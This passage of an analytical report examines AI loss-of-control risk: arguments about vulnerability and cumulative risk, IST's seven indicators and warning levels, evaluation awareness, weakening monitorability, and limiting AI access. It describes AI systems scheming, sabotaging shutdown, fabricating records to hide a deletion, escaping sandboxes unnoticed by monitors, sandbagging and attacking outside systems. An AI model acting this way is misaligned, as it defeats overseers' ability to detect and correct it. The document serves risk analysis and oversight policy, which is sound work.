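The agents in the 2026 incidents lost the access they had gained, so those incidents alone don't show that people will ever lose control for good. Stix and colleagues base their warning about the longer run on a theoretical argument, which comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will become more capable, including in ways that make loss of control easier.
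2. Economic and strategic incentives will lead people to use these systems in riskier settings and let them do more, until society is in a state of vulnerability.
3. Nobody can rule out misalignment or a pure malfunction over the whole time a system is in service.
4. In a state of vulnerability, either of these is enough to cause loss of control.
5. Society should therefore expect to lose control eventually, unless safeguards hold the danger off indefinitely.

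A single AI failure that was hard to contain and did about $1.4 billion in damage, anywhere and at any time, would make the conclusion true, because it would count as bounded loss of control. The premises don't imply that the damage would be permanent, let alone that it would kill everyone, so the argument supports expecting an expensive disaster much more strongly than it supports expecting extinction.

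### Capability, access and refusal

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the prominent sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will become more capable. But they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system has little power if it has no access to anything important. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will get power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting that much power.

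Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect quick progress, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. Expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading agents. This gap offers limited protection against loss of control, because people can check fairly easily whether an electricity schedule works. A system that writes bad papers could still run a grid well enough for a country to come to depend on it.

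The premise about incentives is more open to doubt. Stix and colleagues assume that restrictions on AI systems will eventually become undesirable or too difficult to maintain. Yet they would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They can recommend refusal without predicting that it will happen, but the recommendation does suggest that they think it is possible.

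People who agree on little else also support refusing to hand over control. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both groups say that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team adds that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Their refusal is provisional, so competitive pressure would have time to weaken it.

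Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have their own reasons to keep control of AI systems, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. Governments have often intervened when companies cut corners on safety to beat their rivals, as in mining, meatpacking and aviation. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, partly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because a power station accident mainly hurts the country where it happens.

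Car crashes are easy to regulate because people can see the harm and find out who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation went differently for social media, partly because researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms did. Growing dependence on an AI system looks more like the social media case. At the imaginary grid company, bills fell for three mild winters, and a regulator would have had no accident to investigate. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to keep up with rivals may be greatest.

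Organisations usually test a system on less important work before trusting it with more, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a basic protection. But the grid agent passed every test, and managers gave it more to do because of its good record. Refusal, regulation and testing may keep AI out of many dangerous positions, but the argument by Stix and colleagues needs only one important use where all three fail. Their premise is likely to hold somewhere in the world, but it is much less certain for any given country or industry.

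### Failures that nobody can rule out

Software fails, and no developer can prove in advance that a complex AI system never will. Stix and colleagues point out that solving alignment wouldn't change this, because a pure malfunction doesn't depend on the system's goals. People might also deliberately cause a malfunction or misalignment, for instance by tampering with training data.

But a failure that nobody can rule out may still never happen. Stix and colleagues therefore rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a grave harm without waiting for proof that it is coming. They conclude that society should assume that a state of vulnerability will eventually lead to loss of control. That assumption may be a sensible basis for policy, but it isn't evidence that loss of control will happen.

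Stix and colleagues also speculate that most pathways out of a state of vulnerability end in loss of control. But counting pathways on a diagram doesn't show how likely each one is. A lottery ticket's chance of winning, for example, is far below a half, even though there are only two possible outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection somewhat, because they showed seriously misaligned behaviour in real systems, though not that such behaviour can become catastrophic. The objection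 also doesn't apply to pure malfunction, since nobody thinks the risk of a software fault is zero.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

How worrying the word "eventually" is depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose a society in a state of vulnerability has a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, whatever happened in earlier years. Its chance of keeping control for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, so its chance of losing control at least once is about 39 per cent. Over 100 years, the chance of loss rises to about 63 per cent.

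If safeguards halve the risk every year, the yearly chances are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. Over any number of years, these add up to less than 2 per cent, and the total risk can't exceed their sum. This society could never meet the standard Stix and colleagues set, a guarantee that failure is impossible, but it would probably never lose control.

The table shows these two cases and three others. All the figures are invented.

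| Yearly risk | Total after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% ...) | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 1% at first, growing by a third every year | 41% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Either always 1% or always zero, with even odds | 5% | 20% | 32% |

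If the risk of losing control each year is 1 per cent divided by the number of the year (1 per cent in year one, 0.5 per cent in year two, and so on), loss of control is mathematically certain eventually. But the cumulative probability wouldn't reach 50 per cent for more than 10^29 years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A proof that something will happen eventually is therefore very little use to an emergency planner unless it includes a rate.

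The case with even odds represents a speculative risk. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger doesn't exist, the total probability can never exceed 50 per cent, however long people wait. Safe years would also be evidence against the danger, and 50 of them would lower the probability that this society faces it from 50 per cent to about 38. In practice, safe years may be weaker evidence than this, because years would also seem safe while a system was quietly gathering resources.

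The yearly risk depends on how likely each system is to fail badly and on how many systems could do great damage, so it falls only if safeguards improve faster than the number of such systems grows. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, and safeguards halve the risk per system every year while the number of systems doubles, it stays at 1 per cent. If safeguards cut the risk per system by only a third each year, the yearly risk grows by a third every year, and the cumulative risk passes 40 per cent within a decade.

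Nobody has measured either rate. Two later models took severely harmful actions a little over a third as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations, but running three times as many agents would cancel out that gain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such risks well, because there is no large set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They are probably right, and that is also a reason to doubt confident claims that the risk is low.

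Real years wouldn't be independent either. After a bounded loss of control, people would probably tighten their safeguards, which would lower the risk in later years. But each update to a system could raise the risk again. And if thousands of organisations use the same model, they will tend to fail at the same time, which makes bad years rarer but worse.

### How much the definition settles

Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a single failure is enough to cause loss of control, so the premise that one failure would be enough is close to true by definition. If a catalyst occurred and people kept control, they could conclude that society hadn't been in a state of vulnerability. No evidence could refute such a premise, so the argument depends mostly on whether society ever reaches that state.

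The definition leaves one gap, because not every malfunction would cause loss of control. If the grid agent writes gibberish when somebody types a rare word, it has malfunctioned, but the power stays on. If it schedules power stations that are closed for repair, it may black out the country. The claim that nobody can rule out malfunctions is most obviously true of trivial ones like the gibberish, but loss of control requires one as serious as the wrong schedule. To complete the argument, Stix and colleagues would have to show that malfunctions this serious are also likely enough to expect, and they don't estimate how often these occur.

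*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that misalignment alone is enough to cause loss of control. It borrows from criminology and divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to keep going despite monitoring and intervention. The motives include power-seeking, self-preservation, curiosity beyond the assigned task, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth). On this account, even a power-seeking system may do little damage if its operators can see what it is doing and stop it.

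Stix and colleagues could reply that a system in a state of vulnerability already has every capability it needs, including the ability to evade its monitors. That is a fair reading of their definition, but it makes the state harder to reach. A society with good monitoring might give its AI systems extensive access and still not be vulnerable in this sense.

Pure malfunctions don't fit the criminological framework well, since a faulty program has no motive and doesn't try to evade anyone. They should also be easier to stop, because a scheduling agent that has misread a code won't resist when an engineer corrects it, although the blackout it causes may do enormous damage first. Malfunction is therefore a plausible cause of bounded loss of control, but a much less plausible cause of permanent loss of control, where misalignment is the greater worry.

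### Losing control when everything works

Stix and colleagues hold that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, and they count misalignment as a malfunction. They based this category on two official texts. The EU's Code of Practice says the risk may come from misalignment, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists loss of control among risks from malfunctions. These texts show how officials and experts classify the risk, but not that malfunctions are its only cause.

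Safety engineers know of accidents in which no part fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries to AI. An engineer using this method first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each process, what information the controller receives and how it can act. Danger can come from the way these parts interact, so the whole system could become unsafe even if each AI system in it did exactly what its developers trained it to do.

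On the imaginary grid, for example, the scheduling agent might lower the price of electricity at three in the morning, when demand is usually low. Owners might have set their household batteries to charge whenever electricity is cheap. If 40,000 batteries switched on in the same minute, they could overload the lines, even though no device was faulty and every owner had chosen a reasonable setting.

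This overload is better treated as an exception to the claim that loss of control requires a malfunction. One could instead call it misalignment because nobody intended it, but if every unintended result counts as misalignment, the claim becomes trivial. It is uncertain how large such exceptions could become, because Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple control system and leave systems with several AI agents to later work.

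People can also lose control because they are too slow. Chin and colleagues list late information and mistimed actions among the ways a controller can fail. A regulator that relies on annual figures could lose control of a market that changes every five minutes, even if the figures were accurate and every trading system worked.

Gradual disempowerment, which requires no malfunction, is the most serious exception. Apollo's scale leaves it out, and the claim is easier to defend for the cases the scale covers, since it is hard to imagine an AI system suddenly doing billions of dollars of damage when nothing has gone wrong. But the claim is too strong if it is applied to every kind of loss of control.

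### The case for resilience

Stix and colleagues see three ways to avoid loss of control. Society could avoid becoming vulnerable, which they consider implausible given the incentives. It could refuse to deploy any system that seemed likely to cause loss of control immediately, though it may be impossible to tell beforehand which systems would. Or it could use layers of safeguards to hold off loss of control indefinitely. All three focus on the AI system and what it can access.

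Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on the society around AI. They treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want protection that works even when some systems are misaligned or controlled by people who would misuse them. *AI as Normal Technology* borrows Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as the capacity to deal with harm, so that a society can keep carrying out its essential functions through a shock.

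This matters for Apollo's argument because a society's vulnerability depends partly on how much damage a failure would do. If the grid company had six schedulers keep up their skills, its agent would be as likely to fail as before, but the company might no longer be in a state of vulnerability.

Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful however quickly AI develops. They include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Others involve trade-offs. For example, releasing models openly would let more people use AI for defence and make society less dependent on a few companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

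Slow institutions may also give safeguards time to catch up. Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to change more slowly than AI capabilities do, which would limit how fast exposure grows. But they would like to remove some obstacles, for example by having regulators find faster and more efficient ways to test drugs, so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. Such reforms could be well worth making, but each one also removes some of the delay that gives safeguards time.

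The main objection is that resilience may not be enough against much more capable systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is sufficient. In the joint statement for Asterisk, the AI 2027 team say they expect methods of control other than alignment to fail as systems become more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same statement that their framework will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper, is in use within a decade.

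Resilience therefore helps more against bounded loss of control than against the strict kind, because people can rebuild only after the first. It also costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. After three mild winters, a finance director would probably ask why the grid company was still paying six schedulers, and the same incentives that made the company depend on the agent would push it to cut their jobs.

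## Warning signs and warning levels

Safeguards that cost money in quiet years are easier to justify if people can tell when the danger is growing. Of the three central playbooks, IST's deals most directly with how to tell. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method the US developed after the Second World War to spot missile launches and military build-ups early.

Analysts using this method first list indicators, which are things to watch for. If they fear an invasion, one indicator might be an army moving field hospitals to the border. An indication is evidence that this is happening, such as a satellite photograph of the hospitals. Enough indications can trigger a response that officials planned in advance. In the AI version, an indicator is a kind of behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour in a laboratory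 or in real use.

The comparison with armies is limited because nobody has studied a serious loss of control, whereas analysts have studied many attacks and so know what an army must do before one. IST's indicators instead rest on theory, experiments and the judgement of the experts it consulted.

### The seven indicators

| Indicator | Meaning | A documented case and its setting | Does the case bear on lasting power? |
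| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Claude 3 Opus rewrote its new standing instructions to keep its old goals (laboratory) | Yes, because it resisted correction |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2 per cent of users who were easy to manipulate, and behaved well with the rest (laboratory) | Indirectly, because people can grant access |
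| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | Replit's agent invented over 4,000 user records after deleting a database (real use) | No, only on bad conduct |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs (laboratory) | Yes |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting tools, access or help beyond what anyone has authorised | None listed under this heading; the nearest is models copying themselves to outside servers (laboratory) | Yes, most directly |
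| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but was the wrong one | About 12 per cent of AI-generated code in a sample of 7,700 files had security flaws (real use) | No, only on bad conduct |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment after release | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time (commercial product, tested by researchers) | No, unless the system also becomes harder to correct |

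All the cases that bear directly on lasting power come from experiments. In the cases from real use, AI systems behaved badly, but people could still switch them off.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in practice, so it is surprising that they attribute none of their eleven sets of cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. One case would fit well. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. IST's definition of this indicator includes recruiting human help through manipulation, but the report lists the case under deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming.

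Two of the other cases are weak. People also write insecure code, and models learn from public code with the same flaws, so the coding assistants' insecure code is little evidence that they were pursuing a wrong goal. The 2023 study cited for drift compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. It is good evidence that a company's updates can change how a model behaves, but not that a model loses its alignment through use.

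### Six levels of warning

IST's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A "production" incident is one that happens in live use and not in a test.

| Level | Main criteria |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents |
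| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system or context; or indications that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that can act outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
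| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale; or a system successfully pursues misaligned goals on its own, with effects that cascade across critical infrastructure |

In February 2026, IST did not place the world at any of these levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that this was beyond the scope of their research. But their evidence already ruled out Levels 0 and 1, because it included the Replit deletion, which happened in production.

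The Replit case also shows how hard the criteria are to apply. The report finds three indicators in it, along with concealment and measurable harm. The original table separates the Level 4 conditions with semicolons and doesn't make clear whether any one is enough or the first four must all hold. If one is enough, the incident was "severe", even though Apollo's playbook counts it as only a deviation and the user recovered the data with a single rollback. It was not severe if all four must hold, because such incidents were not widespread.

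In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, distinguished Level 3 from Level 4 more clearly, by whether people could still, in theory, reverse the situation. This rule is close to the durability test for lasting power, and it would put the Replit case well below Level 4. It is better than the list of conditions because a system could meet most of those and still be easy to remove.

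### Rating the summer of 2026

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had moved from testing into production and that all three cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. The summer's incidents supplied the cases that the February report lacked.

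The criteria point to a higher rating.

| Criterion | Did the incidents meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Level 3: a consistent pattern | Yes, since agents from several companies broke into outside systems |
| Level 3: two or more indicators together | Yes. IST found two in the OpenAI case and three in the AISI case |
| Level 3: growing frequency or sophistication | Probably |
| Level 4: widespread incidents | No |
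| Level 4: three indicators in a single case | Yes, in the AISI case |
| Level 4: strategic concealment | Yes. An agent in AISI's test edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless |
| Level 4: measurable harm | Some, including deleted records at one company |
| Level 4: active undermining of safety mechanisms | Partly. OpenAI's agents took over its software store and tried to fake run records |
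| Verma's rule: beyond reversal | No |

Two findings are evidence of growing sophistication. The Institute for Security and Technology notes OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models gave up when they met the same kind of obstacle in its sandbox. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra attempted unapproved attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI's own incident caused no real-world harm.

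Level 3 fits best. The incidents met all or nearly all of its criteria, and Verma's rule keeps them below Level 4 because people regained control each time. IST made its assessment before METR and Anthropic had published their fuller investigations, which partly excuses its rating. But IST's own post already described two indicators in one case and three in another. It also called the AISI case the most concerning because several indicators converged there, and under the scale, such convergence is the reason for assigning a higher level.

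Someone could also argue for Level 1, because the agents were taking tests, some of their safeguards were off, and no customer was using them. IST counts the incidents as production because they affected real systems. That seems right, but the criteria don't say whether "production" refers to the agent or to its target. Careful readers could therefore put the same summer's events at Level 1, 2, 3 or 4. An official who wanted to plan a response to each level would first have to rewrite the criteria.

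### Frequency, severity and the way back down

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modelled IST's scale on several others that measure different things. Britain's terrorism threat levels grade how likely an attack is. The US scale for cyber incidents grades how serious each incident is, DEFCON grades how ready the armed forces are, and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases track how far a disease has spread. IST's scale combines most of these measures. The move from Level 2 to Level 3 depends largely on frequency, while Level 5 depends mainly on failed controls and large-scale harm.

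Suppose a country's first serious AI failure blacked out its grid for a week and nobody could correct the system. It would fit Level 2 as an isolated production incident, but its harm would fit Level 5. If thousands of office agents kept booking meeting rooms without permission, the incidents would be widespread and consistent, so they could reach Level 3 or even Level 4 without hurting anyone.

The scale also doesn't make clear how the warning level could come down. Levels 0 and 1 require that nobody has observed an indication in production, and the criteria set no period after which an old incident stops counting. On a literal reading, the Replit deletion permanently rules out those levels. Separate ratings for how often incidents occur, how much harm they do and how hard they are to reverse would avoid most of these problems. The rating for reversibility would matter most for gradual loss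 of control, because a system can become irreversible before it has done any harm.

### Counting signs once

Requiring several warning signs before raising the alarm is sensible because a larger share of the alarms will be real. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 out of 10,000 AI systems are heading for a serious failure, and that a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of those systems and in 10 per cent of the others. The sign will correctly flag 9 systems and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are real. If officials instead wait until three such signs appear, each independent of the others, they will flag about 7 dangerous systems and 10 safe ones, so about 42 per cent of the alarms are real.

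The improvement depends on the signs being independent, but IST's indicators overlap a great deal. For example, Replit's agent hid a deletion by inventing records and making a false statement about the rollback. The report counts this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but it is essentially one piece of behaviour, so the three labels together are no stronger evidence than one.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November 2026 by researchers mostly based in China, is a more systematic attempt to combine signs. Its three factors break down into 13 aspects:

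- **Motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, and sycophancy.
- **Capability:** autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Evasion:** awareness of the situation, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of controls.

The researchers used 29 tasks to measure these three factors in 13 models, scored each factor between 0 and 1, and multiplied the scores. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.112. If its evasion score fell to 0.1, the total would fall to 0.028. Multiplying makes sense if all three factors are necessary, because a capable model that can't evade its monitors gets a low score. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

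To test whether the scores predicted anything, the researchers wrote 20 simulated scenarios with 20 versions of each, 400 cases in all. In one, an agent short of memory could shut down a competing program and describe this as routine maintenance. The researchers counted a case as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and a monitor, an older OpenAI model, missed it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. That is strong, but the estimate is uncertain with so few models, and a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual models and scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the scores accounted for only about a third of the variation. The scores are better at ranking models than at predicting which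 model will fail in which situation.

Some of the agreement may come from how the researchers designed the scenarios. They built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, so the scores and the scenarios partly measure the same things. In some scenarios they also told the agent to misbehave, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. One scenario included instructions to store malicious code in a hidden folder before deleting the original, which tests the model's obedience to bad instructions as much as any motive of its own.

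The framework also falls short for gradual loss of control because it measures a model but not where people use it, which affects the danger too. A model would get the same score whether it drafted purchase orders or ran a country's electricity grid.

### From laboratory findings and small failures to large ones

Experiments have been fairly good at showing what kinds of misconduct to expect. In 2023 GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker, a small version of what an agent did in AISI's test three years later, when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. They have been much worse at predicting when such behaviour will occur and how often. Anthropic's pre-release checks, for example, gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

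*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against dismissing a bad result because the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. The researchers replayed AISI's incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that seems to excuse an attack may therefore have little to do with why the model attacks.

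In Apollo's playbook, Stix and colleagues suggest that some small deviations may be early warnings, but they leave open which ones. One clear example is the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in a software store in May 2026, which did no obvious damage but led to the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology describes another OpenAI case, in which a model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub instead. This did no harm, but a model that can do this could also escape its sandbox for worse reasons.

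These examples suggest that the amount of damage is a poor guide to how seriously to take a small failure as a warning. It probably matters more whether the agent gained something that outlasts the task, such as a message board or a password, whether it got past a barrier meant to stop it, and whether the same thing happened again after people thought they had fixed it. By these standards, the notes in the software store were a much more serious warning than the Replit deletion, even though the deletion did more immediate harm.

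This is hindsight, however. Nobody has published a count of similar failures that led to nothing, so we cannot say how often such a sign would be a false alarm. To produce that count, companies would have to record harmless failures as carefully as harmful ones, as airlines do with near misses.

### Models that suspect a test

A warning system that relies on tests works only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and use this ability to appear less capable or more cooperative than they are. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* scored 13 models, which averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Most of these models could recognise their circumstances but seldom acted on that knowledge.

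Newer models may be different. In one of AISI's tests before its release in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

To interpret the 96 per cent figure, researchers need to compare what a model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it doesn't. The figure alone doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96 per cent of cases. A model might also suspect a test during ordinary work, and its suspicion would then cause little difference between how it behaves in tests and how it behaves in ordinary work.

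peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that invited cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the older Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in Anthropic's own audit, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices changed, or by how much.

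Apollo Research (2026) warns that this awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that the problem gets harder to detect as models improve. If fewer indications led to a fall from Level 3 to Level 1 on IST's scale, models might have become safer, or they might have become better at recognising when someone was watching.

### What monitors miss

If tests are unreliable, people have to watch systems at work. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Companies often have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI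 had expected.

One such property is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor has much less to read when a model can solve such hard problems without writing anything down. Newer models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

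AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

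Monitoring works fairly well against long or complicated schemes, and AISI still considers it useful. Jordan Taylor, lead author of the December report, has written as a personal view that people can usually catch today's AI systems when they deliberately do bad things, though this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. The trend is more worrying because AISI sees no sign that it will reverse by itself.

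The following day, Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack on Hugging Face, soon after it had closed off its agents' access, supports her argument. Some organisations have worked on both problems. UK AISI added both real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before it resumed most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Monitoring is harder when an agent has legitimate access to a company's systems, because its harmful actions may look like its ordinary work.

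### Signs of dependence

Better monitoring of AI systems would still miss the human-led route. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said the most dangerous scenario is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. The February report also distinguishes losing control *to* AI from losing control *of* it, but all seven indicators track what AI systems do rather than what people have stopped doing.

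The imaginary grid company shows what this leaves out. For ten years its scheduling agent deceives nobody, resists nothing and takes no access that its managers haven't approved. Other measures would give very different results. Suppose the company planted 20 bad schedules a year to see how many its staff caught. The numbers of schedulers and caught errors below are invented.

| Year | IST indicators observed | Staff who can write a schedule by hand | Planted errors caught, out of 20 | Time needed to manage without the agent |
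| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | None | 12 | 17 | About a day |
| 8 | None | 5 | 8 | Up to a year |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | About two years |

On IST's scale the company would be at Level 0 throughout. The last column is the most informative, because it measures how hard it would be to take the agent's power away. It is also the easiest to misjudge without a test. A manager may wrongly believe that retired schedulers would come back in an emergency, or that an old manual still describes the grid. Switching the agent off for a day and having people do the work is the only convincing test.

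Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them is more useful than counting how often staff override the agent. The tests can show that reviewers are getting worse while the agent's results are getting better, when nobody would otherwise think to check.

None of the three playbooks tracks dependence in this way. RAND's is designed to detect incidents that someone can report. Apollo's comes closest because it describes how people hand over access. An organisation could count the affordances and permissions it has granted, but that count would miss the manager's decision not to replace the last scheduler, which changed none of the agent's permissions. A national government would also want to know how many essential services rely on the same model, since a single fault could disable them all at once.

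The grid company could collect these figures itself, but it has little reason to. A switch-off drill costs money and may cause a small blackout, and a bad result would be an argument for filling jobs that the company has just saved money by leaving empty. A regulator would probably have to require the company to collect the figures.

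## Limiting where AI systems are used and what they may do

An organisation that discovers it depends on an AI system may find it hard to take back the system's access, so it is better to limit that access from the start. Apollo's playbook, by Stix and colleagues, recommends that organisations limit a system's deployment context (where it works), affordances (what it can reach) and permissions (what it may do there).

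### Access before capability

Stix and colleagues think it would be ideal to restrict only the AI systems whose capabilities make them dangerous, but they think researchers know too little to work out which capabilities those are.

Experts don't agree on which capabilities matter or where to set thresholds for them. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists hacking, persuasion and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others are thinking), while the EU's Code of Practice includes behaviours such as power-seeking. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was met if AI had substantially accelerated AI development. A model could meet one threshold without meeting the other, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.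 Setting thresholds for combinations of capabilities is even harder. A system that is fairly good at both hacking and deception might be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them, but companies usually set thresholds for one capability at a time.

Access is easier to check than capability. An official who doesn't know how well a model can hack can still find out whether anyone has given it a password for a power station. Even a very persuasive system can't deceive anyone by email if it has no way to send email.

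Limits matter most in what Stix and colleagues call high-stakes contexts, where a failure would probably do severe damage and could spread before anyone stopped it, because the situation is complex and there is little time to act. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Infrastructure and the military each feature in two of the 12 scenarios whose financial cost they estimated. They include AI research and development because a system that speeds it up might quickly lead to far more capable systems. Whether a context is high-stakes also depends on what the system does there. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive is much less worrying than one that helps the same army choose targets.

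The main rule for affordances and permissions is the principle of least privilege, a well-established idea in computer security. Under this principle, a user or program gets only the access its task requires. A payroll clerk, for example, can see salaries but not medical records. The rule limits the damage whatever the cause, whether misalignment, a malfunction or a stolen password.

### An email assistant

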